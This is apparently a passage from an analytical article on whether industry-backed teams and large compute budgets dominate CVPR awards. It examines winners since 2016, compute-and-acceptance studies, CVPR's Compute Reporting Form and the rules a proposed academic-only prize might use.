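CVPR has not announced an academic award. Its 22 June release summing up the conference listed the five honored papers again but didn't mention the complaints. The 2027 call for papers, as of 26 November 2026, doesn't mention awards.

That omission is only weak evidence that the organizers have rejected the idea. A call for papers mostly covers deadlines and submission rules, so it wouldn't necessarily mention a new prize. The page also wasn't fully up to date. The organizers had promised to add details about their use of large language models before the submission deadline of 16 November, but ten days after the deadline the details were still missing.

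The program chairs, who set up the award committee, could still create an academic category before June 2027 without waiting for a vote. They wouldn't need new information from authors, who already list their affiliations. Final decisions on papers are due on 25 February 2027. In 2026 the program chairs began collecting award recommendations just after that stage, so they have time to decide what the prizes will be.

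CVPR had acted on compute before anyone complained, by tying several awards to the Compute Reporting Form that authors filled in for 2026. Under CVPR's instructions, authors who completed the first three sections could earn an "Efficient CVPR" badge or a "Compute Gold Star". Those who completed every section and attached logs of their training runs could also compete to be "Compute Transparency Champion". Authors had to submit the form, but they could opt out of giving the figures.

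The Compute Transparency Champion award went to a paper on adding a sense of touch to computer-rendered 3D scenes, according to the Technical University of Munich's news item *CVPR‘26 Compute Transparency Champion award* (2026). The paper won for reporting its computing resources and methods unusually well, which a company with thousands of GPUs could also do. The efficiency badge is closer to what Tagliasacchi wanted because it gives some credit for getting good results with less computing, but it is a much smaller honor than Best Paper.

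CVPR has promised the community a full report on the compute data. The report could be useful in this dispute if few authors opted out and the organizers show the award candidates' data separately.

The organizers' position on code looks much the same as before the complaints. In its advice for 2025, CVPR "strongly" encouraged authors to release code and data and expected code with accepted papers, but didn't require it. Submitting code was also optional in 2026, and the 2027 call for papers has no rule about releasing it.

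## Do companies usually win these prizes?

From 2016 to 2025, half of CVPR's top prizes (12 of 24) went to papers with at least one author at a company. In every year from 2017 to 2025, at least one top prize went to a team with no company author, but in 2026 all the top prizes went to teams with one. The critics had noticed a real change, but chance could easily produce it.

### The winners since 2016

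TCPAMI's list of past winners gives only titles and authors, so the affiliations in the table come from the papers. A "mixed" paper has authors from at least one company and at least one university or research institute. Some years have more than two winners because CVPR occasionally gives the same prize to two papers.

| Year | Prize | Paper (short title) | Affiliations | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
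| 2016 | Best | Deep Residual Learning | Microsoft | Company-only |
| 2016 | Student | Structural-RNN | Cornell, Stanford, Brain of Things | Mixed |
| 2017 | Best | Densely Connected Convolutional Networks | Cornell, Tsinghua, Facebook | Mixed |
| 2017 | Best | Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images | Apple | Company-only |
| 2017 | Student | Computational Imaging on the Electric Grid | Technion, Toronto | Academic-only |
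| 2018 | Best | Taskonomy | Stanford, UC Berkeley | Academic-only |
| 2018 | Student | Total Capture | Carnegie Mellon | Academic-only |
| 2019 | Best | A Theory of Fermat Paths | Carnegie Mellon, Toronto, University College London | Academic-only |
| 2019 | Student | Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching | UC Santa Barbara, Duke, Microsoft | Mixed |
| 2020 | Best | Probably Symmetric Deformable 3D Objects | Oxford | Academic-only |
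| 2020 | Student | BSP-Net | Simon Fraser, Google | Mixed |
| 2021 | Best | GIRAFFE | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Tübingen | Academic-only |
| 2021 | Student | Task Programming | Caltech, Northwestern | Academic-only |
| 2022 | Best | Learning to Solve Hard Minimal Problems | ETH Zurich, Washington, Georgia Tech, Czech Technical University | Academic-only |
| 2022 | Student | EPro-PnP | Tongji, Alibaba | Mixed |
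| 2023 | Best | Visual Programming | Allen Institute for AI | Nonprofit |
| 2023 | Best | Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wuhan, SenseTime | Mixed |
| 2023 | Student | 3D Registration with Maximal Cliques | Northwestern Polytechnical | Academic-only |
| 2024 | Best | Generative Image Dynamics | Google | Company-only |
| 2024 | Best | Rich Human Feedback | Google and four universities | Mixed |
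| 2024 | Student | Mip-Splatting | Tübingen, ShanghaiTech, Czech Technical University | Academic-only |
| 2024 | Student | BioCLIP | Ohio State, UC Irvine, Rensselaer, Microsoft | Mixed |
| 2025 | Best | VGGT | Oxford, Meta | Mixed |
| 2025 | Student | Neural Inverse Rendering | Toronto, Vector Institute, Carnegie Mellon | Academic-only |

Of the 24 papers, three came from company-only teams, nine from mixed teams, eleven from academic-only teams and one from a nonprofit. Companies rarely win alone, and no company-only team has won the student prize in this period.

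The nonprofit is the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up. It is neither a company, a university nor a public institute, but it has more engineers and GPUs than most computer science departments. Anyone who cares mainly about resources might count it as a company, which would bring the company total to 13 of 24. Two other unusual labs don't affect the count. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the backing of the Chinese state, but its winning paper also had authors at the company SenseTime. The Vector Institute in Toronto is a nonprofit with government funding and close ties to the university, so it fits with the public research institutes.

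Affiliations also don't show all company support. Taskonomy counts as academic-only, but it acknowledges a gift from Amazon Web Services and a research award from Google. If the gift paid for computing time, the paper was arguably industry-supported too.

Andrea Tagliasacchi, who called for the academic award in 2026, co-wrote one of the mixed papers, BSP-Net, while at Google. The other two authors were at Simon Fraser University. BSP-Net won Best Student Paper in 2020, so a mixed paper winning the student award is not new. This doesn't make the complaint wrong, and someone who has worked in both industry and academia may well understand the difference in resources better than most.

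### Is there a trend?

It depends on the prize and the starting year. All three Best Papers of 2016 and 2017 had company authors, but none of the next five did. From 2023 to 2026, five of the six Best Papers had company authors, and the sixth came from the Allen Institute.

The jump after 2022 is weaker evidence than it looks. If you shuffled the 11 Best Papers of 2018 to 2026 at random, all five industry-supported ones would land in the last six places only about 1.3% of the time. But we chose to split the list at 2022 after seeing the results. There are many other places to split it, and some of them would have looked dramatic by luck.

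The student prize doesn't show the same rise. Four of the seven winning papers from 2016 to 2022 had company authors, as did two of the five since. If companies were taking over CVPR's prizes in general, we'd expect their share of the student prize to rise too.

Company wins are not new. Researchers at Siemens co-wrote the Best Paper of 2000, and a lone author at Mitsubishi Electric's research lab won in 2001. The 2011 winner, which described how Microsoft's Kinect camera tracks a player's body, had only Microsoft authors. Google won in 2013 and NEC's American lab in 2014. So the five years without a company-backed Best Paper, from 2018 to 2022, may be the exception, though they are recent enough that many of today's professors would remember them as normal.

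The table covers 24 papers, which is too few to distinguish a gradual shift from a run of luck.

### Was 2026 unusual?

A coin makes a useful comparison. Eight of the years from 2016 to 2026 had exactly one Best Paper and one Best Student Paper. If a fair coin decided each time whether a winner had company authors, then on average companies would be on both papers in two of those years, on one in four years, and on neither in two. The actual record fits perfectly:

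- **Both:** 2016 and 2026
- **One:** 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2025
- **Neither:** 2018 and 2021

The fit is partly luck and depends on a technicality. The 2016 student winner counts as mixed only because one author, Ashutosh Saxena, listed Brain of Things, a startup he had co-founded. If he hadn't, 2026 would be the only one of the eight years with company authors on both papers. Even then, having one such year when two are expected would hardly suggest favoritism.

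A better test would start from the papers that could have won. Let p be the share of the 74 award candidates that were industry-supported. If the award committee had drawn winners from a hat, the chance of both top prizes going to industry-supported papers would be about p × p. The chance of four or more among the five honored papers would be about

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The first term covers exactly four such papers, and the second covers all five. Both chances depend heavily on p:

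| Share of candidates with industry support (p) | Both top prizes | At least four of five honors |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 19% |
| 60% | 36% | 34% |
| 70% | 49% | 53% |

There doesn't seem to be a published figure for the share of award candidates with company authors. The 2026 program marks the candidates with a trophy but doesn't list affiliations. In 2025 there were only 15 candidates, counting the 14 on CVPR's online list and the Best Student Paper. At least six of them had authors at Google, Meta or NVIDIA, so the share that year was at least 40%.

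The share of papers with a company author may have been higher in 2026. In CVPR's online author records (2026), seven of the first ten papers have at least one author at a company. These are ordinary accepted papers rather than award candidates, and the first ten aren't a random sample. Even in a random sample, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Still, a p between 40% and 70% seems reasonable, which would put the chance of a double win between about one in six and one in two.

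So the result is only weak evidence about the judges. If half the candidates had industry support, a biased committee that picked such papers 80% of the time would give them both prizes 64% of the time, compared with 25% for a random draw. A double win should therefore raise our odds of bias by a factor of about 2.6, but if we thought bias unlikely to begin with, we should still think so.

The calculation also has limits that more data on p wouldn't fix. Only papers with a student as first author can win the student prize, so its p could differ from that of Best Paper. The same seven people choose all the winners, so if they like large 3D models one year, several prizes may go to papers on them. Judges are also supposed to pick the best papers, not random ones, so if companies wrote better papers, they would win more than their share without any bias.

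Most importantly, the hat only tests how the committee chooses winners from the candidates. If company teams have an advantage in getting accepted and nominated, p already includes it, and even a perfectly fair committee would pass it on to the winners. Comparing p among all submissions, accepted papers and candidates would show where any advantage arises.

### What happened at other conferences?

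Academic teams did well at other big AI conferences in the year before CVPR 2026. The most relevant is ICCV, which has the same two sponsors as CVPR and gave both of its top prizes in October 2025 to papers from purely academic teams. One, from Carnegie Mellon, was about generating toy-brick structures that don't fall over. Jun-Yan Zhu, who later sat on the CVPR 2026 award committee, was an author. The other was the Technion's FlowEdit, the slower photo editor that Lu and colleagues compared with ChordEdit.

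| Conference | A winner without company authors | A winner with company authors |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Princeton) | *CollabLLM* (Stanford, Microsoft and others) |
| ICCV 2025 | Both top prizes (Carnegie Mellon; Technion) | Neither top prize |
| NeurIPS 2025 | *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (École Normale Supérieure, Bocconi) | *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Alibaba and universities) |
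| AAAI 2026 | *Model Change for Description Logic Concepts* (Oslo, Cardiff) | *LLM2CLIP* (Tongji, Microsoft and others) |

Across the last two CVPRs and the ICCV between them, three of the six top papers had company authors, which is again half.

Unlike CVPR, the other three conferences give several equal prizes instead of a single Best Paper. AAAI, for example, named five outstanding papers in its main program, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2026 outstanding paper award winners* (2026). If each prize were equally likely to go to a paper with or without industry support, industry-supported papers would win all five only about 3% of the time, compared with 25% when there are two prizes. Some of the disappointment at CVPR may come from having so few top prizes.

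More prizes also leave room for more kinds of research. The AAAI paper on description logic is theoretical work on how to revise formal definitions, and a large GPU cluster probably wouldn't have helped its two authors.

Companies' share of AI research depends on how it is measured. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% the year before, but academia was still the leading source of highly cited research. CVPR prizes go to papers, but more and more of the winning papers present a large model, so it isn't surprising that companies' share of the prizes falls between their share of notable models and their share of highly cited research.

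### How papers become mixed

Most industry-supported winners since 2016 also have university authors. This happens in several common ways, which make it hard to say whether the company or the university deserves the credit.

The simplest is an internship. A doctoral student spends a few months at a company, uses its computers and writes a paper with its researchers. The first author of EPro-PnP, the Best Student Paper of 2022, did part of the work as an intern at Alibaba. Four of the 2026 student winner's authors were Microsoft interns. The student gets resources that the university can't offer, and the company can assess a potential employee over several months.

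A paper can also look less academic than it was when interns list only the company as their affiliation. The 2016 Best Paper, on deep residual learning, lists Microsoft as its only affiliation, but two of its four authors, Xiangyu Zhang and Shaoqing Ren, were doctoral students at Chinese universities at the time.

A paper can also count as industry-supported because an author holds a joint appointment. InstructMix2Mix, an image-editing paper in CVPR's 2026 records, has two authors. One is at the Technion in Israel, and the other, Or Litany, is listed under "NVIDIA / Technion", so the paper counts as industry-supported. Sometimes the records list only the company, as with Marco Pavone, who appears under NVIDIA but is also a professor at Stanford.

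Companies also help pay for some doctorates. In France, a national scheme called CIFRE lets a company employ a doctoral student for three years while a public laboratory supervises the research and the state covers part of the cost. Such a student has good reason to list both the company and the laboratory as affiliations. Other companies only give money to a university group, and that funding usually appears in the acknowledgments, not under the authors' names.

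People also change jobs and keep working with their old colleagues. When D4RT won, the University of Oxford celebrated it as a success for the university in *Oxford Visual Geometry Group researchers awarded Best Paper at CVPR 2026* (2026), which described the authors as current or former members of Oxford. It is natural for a graduate who now works at Google DeepMind to write a paper with a former supervisor.

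That Oxford group has contributed to three Best Papers in seven years. The 2020 paper listed only Oxford, although Facebook helped to fund it. The 2025 paper listed Oxford and Meta (formerly Facebook), and Andrea Vedaldi and Christian Rupprecht co-wrote both. The 2026 paper listed Oxford and Google DeepMind. Counted by affiliation, that is one win for academia and two for industry-supported research, even though much of the expertise came from the same group.

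## Does more computing power win acceptance and prizes?

Papers made with more GPUs seem to have better chances of acceptance and prizes, but nobody has shown that the GPUs are the reason. The best evidence on prizes comes from language processing, a neighboring field, where having ten times as many GPUs is associated with a rise in the chance of an award from about 2% to 3.5%. The only evidence on acceptance at CVPR is an attendee's report of a strong correlation, which gave no figures.

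Andrea Tagliasacchi objected to computing power winning prizes, but counting company affiliations doesn't really test whether it does. Some company papers need little hardware, and some university labs own a lot of it. A proper test needs data on the hardware used for each paper, which few people have tried to collect.

### GPUs and awards in language processing

The largest attempt to answer this question is *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, by Shuai Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026). They collected 13,921 papers from 2020 to 2025 from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading conferences on language processing.

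The team used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to list the GPUs used in each paper's own experiments. They first removed the introductions and reviews of earlier work, where any hardware mentioned was probably someone else's, then gave the model the remaining text in short overlapping passages. They also labeled 400 papers by hand to check the results. The model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false entries and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93 for the type of GPU and 0.88 for the type and number together.

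Only 5,360 papers, or 38.5%, gave both the type and number of GPUs. Papers with company authors were about as likely as others to report their GPUs, after adjusting for year, conference and topic. The missing data would be a serious problem if companies disclosed less than universities.

The team then calculated each paper's GPU capability:

capability = largest value of (number of GPUs × peak speed of one GPU)

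Peak speed is measured in teraflops, or trillions of arithmetic operations per second. Suppose a team trained its model on eight A100s, which have a peak speed of 312 teraflops each, and ran some tests on four older V100s, at about 112 each. The A100s total 2,496 teraflops and the V100s about 448. The paper's capability is 2,496, because the formula uses only the larger setup. The median paper in 2025 had 1,248 teraflops, the equivalent of four A100s.

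This measures how powerful the hardware was, so eight A100s count the same whether they ran for an afternoon or for three months. Chen and colleagues checked 240 of the papers that reported GPUs, and only 92 gave any indication of how much the GPUs were used, such as running time.

### What the top fifth won

In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers in the study with the most GPU capability had 83.9% to 89.9% of the total, but won only 20% to 33% of the awards.

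The first range reflects only how unevenly hardware is distributed, so comparing it with the second doesn't show that compute hardly matters. If two papers out of ten use 100 GPUs each and the other eight use four each, the top two use 86% of the GPUs, but nobody would expect them to win 86% of the awards.

The right comparison is with 20%. If compute had nothing to do with awards, the top fifth of papers would win about a fifth of them. Let s be the share of awards that the top fifth won. Their chance of an award, relative to that of the other papers, is then

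(s / 0.2) / ((1 − s) / 0.8) = 4s / (1 − s)

If the top fifth of papers by computing power win 20% of the awards, they have no advantage. If they win 33%, a paper in the top fifth is about twice as likely to win as one outside it, and if they win 84%, it is 21 times as likely. The yearly results range from no advantage to a large one, which isn't surprising with so few awards. Among papers that reported both the type and number of GPUs, only 111 won anything in six years.

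The top fifth's share of citations was steadier, at 27% to 32% each year. Of its papers, 14.5% were among the most-cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the other papers.

### More GPUs or better ones?

Papers that used a lot of hardware differ from other papers in many ways, so Chen and colleagues also ran regressions. These compare papers from the same conference and year, and adjust for topic (one of 29), number of authors and number of organizations. The table gives the estimated change in a paper's chance of winning an award, in percentage points.

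| Difference in hardware | Change in chance of an award | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the total capability | +0.86 | −0.02 to +1.74 |
| Ten times as many GPUs | +1.33 | +0.23 to +2.43 |
| Newer GPUs (A100 generation or later) | −0.25 | −1.29 to +0.79 |

Only the number of GPUs is clearly associated with awards. The team confirmed this using a method designed for rare events. Papers with ten times as many GPUs had 1.71 times the odds of an award (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 2.44). About 2.1% of the papers won an award, so for a typical paper, ten times as many GPUs would go with a chance of roughly 3.5%. Twice as many would go with about 18% higher odds.

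These results are too uncertain to show that the number of GPUs matters and their speed doesn't. The interval for total capability only just includes zero, and the interval for newer GPUs is wide enough to include a useful benefit. Most labs also upgraded from V100s to A100s at around the same time, so GPU speed differs less between labs within a single year, which makes its effect harder to estimate.

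The team stresses that hardware explains little, since adding total capability to the award model raised R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for, by only 0.0011. But R² is nearly always tiny for rare events, even when a factor greatly changes their probability. Suppose half of all papers had a 1.33% chance of an award and the other half had twice that. Knowing which half a paper was in would give an R² of only about 0.002.

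These awards are also much easier to win than CVPR's. About one paper in 50 received an award, including outstanding papers and honorable mentions. At CVPR 2026, a similar share of accepted papers became award candidates (74 of 4,089), but only five won an honor. The study is therefore better evidence about which papers get shortlisted than about which win Best Paper.

All 13,921 papers had been accepted, so the study can't compare them with rejected ones. Its closest substitute is a comparison with 9,917 papers in Findings, a companion publication for sound papers that miss the main program. Among papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four in the main program and two in Findings. This is consistent with hardware helping acceptance, but the comparison doesn't adjust for topic or year.

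### Accepted and rejected papers

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, did look at rejected papers, though not many. They studied 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks). The papers came from eight machine learning and language processing conferences, not including CVPR, and only 5.7% were about computer vision.

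The data can't support the introduction's claim that greater access to GPUs is linked to higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, because only ICLR publishes its rejected and withdrawn submissions. The sample included a little over 600 of these. On average they had fewer GPUs, less total speed and smaller teams than accepted papers, but Hao and colleagues describe the two distributions as "very similar" and warn that the sample is small.

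The averages are also sensitive to outliers. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs but a mean of 46, with a standard deviation of 933. Only about a thousand papers stated a number, so a single paper with 30,000 GPUs, or a single extraction error of that size, would be enough to produce that spread. The team also removed 123 rejected papers that were later accepted at another conference in the sample. This probably left a weaker group of rejected papers, which would exaggerate any advantage of the accepted ones.

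The findings on citations are closer to those from language processing. Institutions with more computing power tended to produce papers that were cited more. The link was modest for the number of GPUs and stronger for total speed in teraflops, whereas Chen and colleagues found that the number of GPUs was the more consistent predictor. Because the two studies differ on which measure predicts citations better, it's hard to build a theory on either result.

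According to the abstract, there was no strong correlation between compute and whether a paper came from a university or a company. Only papers on pre-training, the compute-intensive first stage of building a model, used significantly more GPUs than others. Yet the same team found that industry dominated the highest range of total speed. Both findings can be true if most papers use similar amounts of compute and a few company papers use far more. Classifying papers by only the senior author's affiliation may also hide some of the gap. A paper by a professor and five company engineers would count as academic if the professor was the senior author.

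In the language-processing study, papers with a company author had 85% more computing power than other papers from the same year and conference and on the same topic. That is about the same as having seven GPUs instead of four, a real advantage but a smaller one than people may imagine Google has over a university.

The most useful part of the work by Hao and colleagues may be the survey. They asked 229 first authors about the resources behind 312 papers. For 140 of these papers, they could compare the number of GPUs in the paper with the number the author gave them:

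| Author's answer | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More GPUs than the paper reported | 65 | 46.4% |
| The same number | 54 | 38.6% |
| Fewer GPUs than the paper reported | 21 | 15.0% |

Some authors said they used the extra GPUs for experiments left out of the final paper. Any study that relies on published numbers, including the one on awards, will miss this work.

### CVPR's Compute Reporting Form

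CVPR 2026 was in a position to do much better, because its Compute Reporting Form covered rejected submissions as well as accepted ones. The form had five sections:

| Section | Contents | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware, including the type, number and memory of GPUs | Yes |
| 2 | Compute needed to reproduce the main result, and the strongest competing method | No |
| 3 | Compute for the whole project, including failed attempts | No |
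| 4 | Anonymized logs of training runs | No |
| 5 | Verification and comments | Yes |

According to CVPR, the required parts took about five minutes. Authors who opted out of giving figures could explain why in the comments, and acceptable reasons included "proprietary constraints" and "competitive considerations". Companies are more likely than universities to have such reasons, so the biggest users of compute may be missing from the data.

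CVPR gave inconsistent accounts of who could see the forms. According to its guidelines, only the Compute Reporting Committee would review them, but according to a separate clarification, only the program chairs could see the data. The program chairs also draw up the list of award candidates, so their access could matter in principle. But CVPR promised not to use the forms in reviewing or acceptance decisions, and there is no sign that anyone used them for the awards.

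The committee had six chairs, according to AiScholar's online listing, *The IEEE/CVF Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition 2026*. Three of them, Sasha Luccioni, Roy Schwartz and Emma Strubell, are known for research on AI's energy use. The organizers hoped that evidence of a strong link between computing power and acceptance would encourage governments to provide more computing power to poorly equipped institutions, or encourage researchers to develop more efficient methods.

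They presented some results at the conference in June. The newsletter writer mlhonk took the main message to be that acceptance "correlated strongly with a higher GPU count". Machine Heart's *ResNet and YOLO Win Time-Tested Awards at CVPR 2026* (2026), a condensed news report, gives averages of four GPUs per researcher and 40 GB of memory per project. The units look garbled, since a single A100 has at least 40 GB, but four GPUs is also the median in both other studies.

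Without a figure, "strongly" is hard to interpret. With about 16,000 submissions, even a very weak correlation would be easy to distinguish from chance. A correlation of 0.03, for example, would be almost four standard errors from zero. Yet the half of submissions with more GPUs would have an acceptance rate of about 26.7%, compared with 24.1% for the other half. We can't tell from mlhonk's account whether the real gap was two percentage points or 20.

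CVPR promised a full report, and any figures in it should replace these secondhand ones. A notice on the conference website, dated 28 October and headlined "CVPR 2026 Program Committee Releases Compute Report", may refer to that report. But the notice has no year, and it may be an old announcement about the form, since authors were preparing their forms in autumn 2025.

CVPR's policy is to permanently delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference, in early December 2026. After that, nobody can check whether the award candidates had more GPUs than other accepted papers, unless the organizers have already added that information to the anonymized data.

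### Why might papers with more GPUs do better?

Some papers, especially those on pre-training, probably did better because more GPUs let the team train a larger model, which got better results and impressed the judges. This explanation fits the typical paper less well, because it used four GPUs, which aren't enough to train a very large model from scratch. A large cluster also isn't necessary for an honor, since ChordEdit received one using a single GPU.

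mlhonk, who works in the industry, favors a different explanation, which is that more GPUs let a team run more experiments. Suppose each idea has a 10% chance of working. A team that can afford to test four ideas has a 34% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁴), while a team that can test 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰). The final model might be small and cheap in both cases. The survey answers about unreported GPUs fit this explanation, and so does D4RT, whose main training run was fairly modest but came with many smaller models for comparison.

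CVPR's form could help to separate these two explanations, although the relevant sections were optional. Suppose a team needed 500 GPU-hours to reproduce its main result (section 2) but 10,000 for the whole project (section 3). The project then used 20 times as much computing as the main result. If that ratio predicted acceptance better than the computing used for the main result did, experimentation would look more important than large models.

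GPUs may also be a sign of other advantages. A lab that can buy a cluster can usually hire engineers to run it and pay people to label data. The rejected ICLR papers had smaller teams as well as fewer GPUs. In language processing, the link between GPUs and awards remained after adjusting for the number of authors, but that adjustment doesn't account for the authors' skill or how much paid help they had.

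Choice of topic could produce a correlation by itself. For example, half of all submissions might be about video generation, use 16 GPUs each and have a 30% acceptance rate, while the other half are about camera geometry, use two GPUs each and have a 20% acceptance rate. Papers with more GPUs would then be accepted more often overall, even if extra GPUs made no difference within either topic. Chen and colleagues adjusted for topic and still found a link with awards. There is no indication that the correlation presented at CVPR was adjusted in this way.

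Prestige could also explain some of the link between computing power and success, since famous labs tend to have more GPUs and reviewers may recognize their work despite double-blind reviewing. The award regressions didn't adjust for reputation, but some of the citation regressions did. Adjusting for authors' past citations and experience and the standing of their institutions reduced the estimated benefit of ten times the capability only from 3.13 to 2.74 percentile points. Prestige should affect citations at least as much as it affects anonymous reviewing, because readers can see the names on a paper before they cite it. So it probably doesn't explain most of the link, though past citations are an imperfect measure of reputation.

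Finally, reviewers may favor large experiments or demand comparisons that only a well-equipped lab can run. COLM, a conference on language models, tries to counter this. In guidelines that Hao and colleagues reproduce, it asks reviewers to remember that most researchers don't have large-scale compute, and to take a chance on small-scale results even though some won't hold up in larger models.

If compute helps because it lets people test more ideas, the resulting papers may be better, and judges may be right to pick them. The unfairness would then be in who has access to GPUs. If judges are impressed by scale for its own sake, the judging itself is unfair.

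The cleanest way to test whether compute causes success would be to give GPUs to randomly chosen labs and follow their papers. Public programs that lend computing time to researchers could come close by holding a lottery among equally good applicants, or by comparing those who narrowly got time with those who narrowly missed out. Either method would largely control for prestige, staffing and choice of topic, because the two groups would start out similar. But prizes are so rare that such a study could realistically measure only acceptances and citations.

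## Would a separate award for academic work help?

An academic award would probably help the few teams that won it, but it would do little for university researchers who lack computing power. It would also be hard to define. Of the five papers honored in 2026, only ChordEdit clearly passes any of four plausible eligibility rules. Public computing programs and awards for efficient research more directly address Andrea Tagliasacchi's complaint that prizes go to computing power.

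Nobody seems to have published a detailed case for or against the award, but the main arguments are easy enough to work out.

### The case for it

The best argument is that a good idea from a small team can lose to a company's system for reasons mostly unrelated to the idea. mlhonk noticed hundreds of papers at CVPR 2026 that were already outdated because a leading AI lab had since released a better image or video generator, or a big company had a stronger paper on the same topic. A separate prize would let judges compare ideas from teams with more similar resources.

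Research that needs little computing power is also easier for others to check and build on. Li and colleagues replicated ChordEdit and found that its main step makes coarse changes to a photo, while the optional last step adds fine detail. They also suggested choosing the noise level to suit each prompt. Many university labs could make such contributions, but few could retrain SAM 3D, whose training took hundreds of GPUs.

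A prize is probably worth more to a student at Guangdong University of Technology than to someone who has already worked at Google DeepMind, but it might not keep that student in academia. Miserocchi and colleagues found that acceptance at a leading conference makes a move to industry more likely, and a prize could well do the same. That would help the winners more than the universities hoping to keep them.

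The award could also affect what students think is possible. If every winning paper comes from a company or an internship, ambitious students may decide there is no point in trying anything else. Seeing a university team win each year for excellent work done with its own resources might persuade some of them otherwise.

### Objections and replies

Some researchers might see the award as a consolation prize for papers that weren't good enough for Best Paper. Judges might start to treat it as the academics' share and leave the main prizes to companies. But Best Student Paper excludes most authors too, and it is still one of the two most prestigious prizes at the conference. The organizers could also choose Best Paper first, from all the candidates, and let an academic winner take both prizes.

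A harder objection to answer is that the award would usually have been redundant. In every year from 2017 to 2025, at least one of CVPR's top prizes went to an academic-only paper, so an academic award would have gone either to a paper that already had a top prize or to one the judges liked less. The award would not have been redundant in 2016 or 2026, when no academic-only paper won a top prize.

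An academic award would also conflict with the principle that prizes should depend on what people found, not who they are. Of two equally good papers, one could be ineligible because a co-author had taken a job at NVIDIA. Supporters could reply that the student prize already depends on who the first author is, and that judges would still pick the best paper within the category. This reply is only partly convincing, because almost every researcher is a student at some point and so has a chance at the student prize, while an academic award would permanently divide people by employer.

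Finally, the award might discourage universities from working with companies, because a company co-author could make a paper ineligible. This effect would probably be small. If half of the 4,089 papers accepted in 2026 were academic-only, the average one would have had about a 1-in-2,000 chance of winning. To almost any student, a summer with a company's GPUs and engineers is worth far more than that chance. Teams would be more likely to keep collaborating and leave the company off the title page.

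But the same odds weaken one argument for the award. If a prize is too unlikely to put students off an internship, it is also too unlikely to determine what they work on. Any broader effect would have to come from the attention the winners attract.

### Which of the 2026 papers would qualify?

The table shows how four possible rules would apply to the five honored papers. The cap of 10,000 GPU-hours is only an example. At $3 per GPU-hour, that much compute would cost $30,000, which is a lot for a small lab but affordable for many university groups.

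| Paper | No company affiliation | University first author | No company compute or funding | Under 10,000 GPU-hours for the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RT | Fails | Unclear | Fails | Unclear; the main training run would pass |
| Native and Compact Structured Latents | Fails | Passes if a joint affiliation counts | Fails | Unclear |
| NitroGen | Fails | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| SAM 3D | Fails | Fails | Fails | Almost certainly fails |
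| ChordEdit | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Passes |

**Excluding papers with a company affiliation** is the easiest rule to apply, since the program chairs can read the affiliations on the title page. It would also leave enough competition. If 40% to 70% of the 74 award candidates had industry support, 22 to 44 would have been eligible. But authors could get around the rule by listing only their university or by borrowing a company's computers.

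If the award required a first author from a university, the organizers would have to decide whether a joint affiliation is enough, because Xiang and colleagues list their first author under both Tsinghua and Microsoft Research. If it is, the award could go to a paper with six Microsoft employees among its authors, which is unlikely to be what the critics wanted. CVPR's listing doesn't show whether D4RT's first author is at a university, because it names the team's institutions without matching them to individual authors.

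This rule is easy to game. NitroGen has three co-leads. The first, Loïc Magne, lists only NVIDIA as an affiliation, but Anas Awadalla also lists Stanford and Guanzhi Wang also lists Caltech. The same research could have qualified if either of them had gone first. On SAM 3D, seven core contributors share equal credit, and alphabetical order determines which of them comes first.

**No company compute or funding.** This rule most closely matches the complaint about unequal resources. A salary is a form of funding, so any paper with a company employee among its authors fails, whoever owned the chips. Lu and colleagues ran ChordEdit on one GPU, but the paper is still hard to classify because its main text has no funding statement. NVIDIA used to donate Titan cards to university labs, and under a strict rule one donated card would disqualify a paper.

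The organizers would also have to decide whether using a company's pretrained model counts as using company compute. ChordEdit's main results rely on Stability AI's SD-Turbo. If that counts, none of the five papers would qualify, and neither would much other university research that starts from a company's model. If it doesn't, a company could help a favored team by training a model and releasing it just before the deadline.

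ChordEdit easily meets **a cap on total compute**. Its standard test has 700 images and takes less than five minutes to run once, at 0.38 seconds per image. Even if the team's GPU had run nonstop for a year, it would have used only 8,760 GPU-hours.

D4RT's main training run took about 3,100 chip-hours, so three runs of that size would fit under the cap, but D4RT doesn't give a total for the whole project. The Best Student Paper trained its generator on 32 H100s, which would reach the cap in 13 days, but the actual training time is unknown. NitroGen's hardware is also unknown.

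We can make a rough estimate for SAM 3D, although Chen and colleagues don't report training hours. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The part of SAM 3D that predicts shape has 1.2 billion parameters, and the team trained it on about 5.2 trillion tokens before the final stages, which takes about 3.7 × 10²² operations. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so this training would take roughly 83,000 GPU-hours. The true figure might be half that, because the parameters are split between two networks and each token goes through only one. But the estimate leaves out the texture model, the final stages and every failed attempt, so SAM 3D almost certainly used more than 10,000 GPU-hours.

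A compute cap has its own loopholes. A team could count only the run that worked, start from someone else's expensive model, or use newer chips. An H100, for example, has about three times the peak speed of an A100. Counting arithmetic operations would account for faster chips, but not for unreported runs. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, where no prize was at stake, nearly half of the authors had used more GPUs than their papers reported.

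A compute cap also wouldn't exclude companies. D4RT might have qualified if the rest of the project used little compute. Including companies is a drawback if the award is meant to honor universities, but an advantage if the aim is to stop large compute budgets from determining who wins.

### Professors who also work at companies

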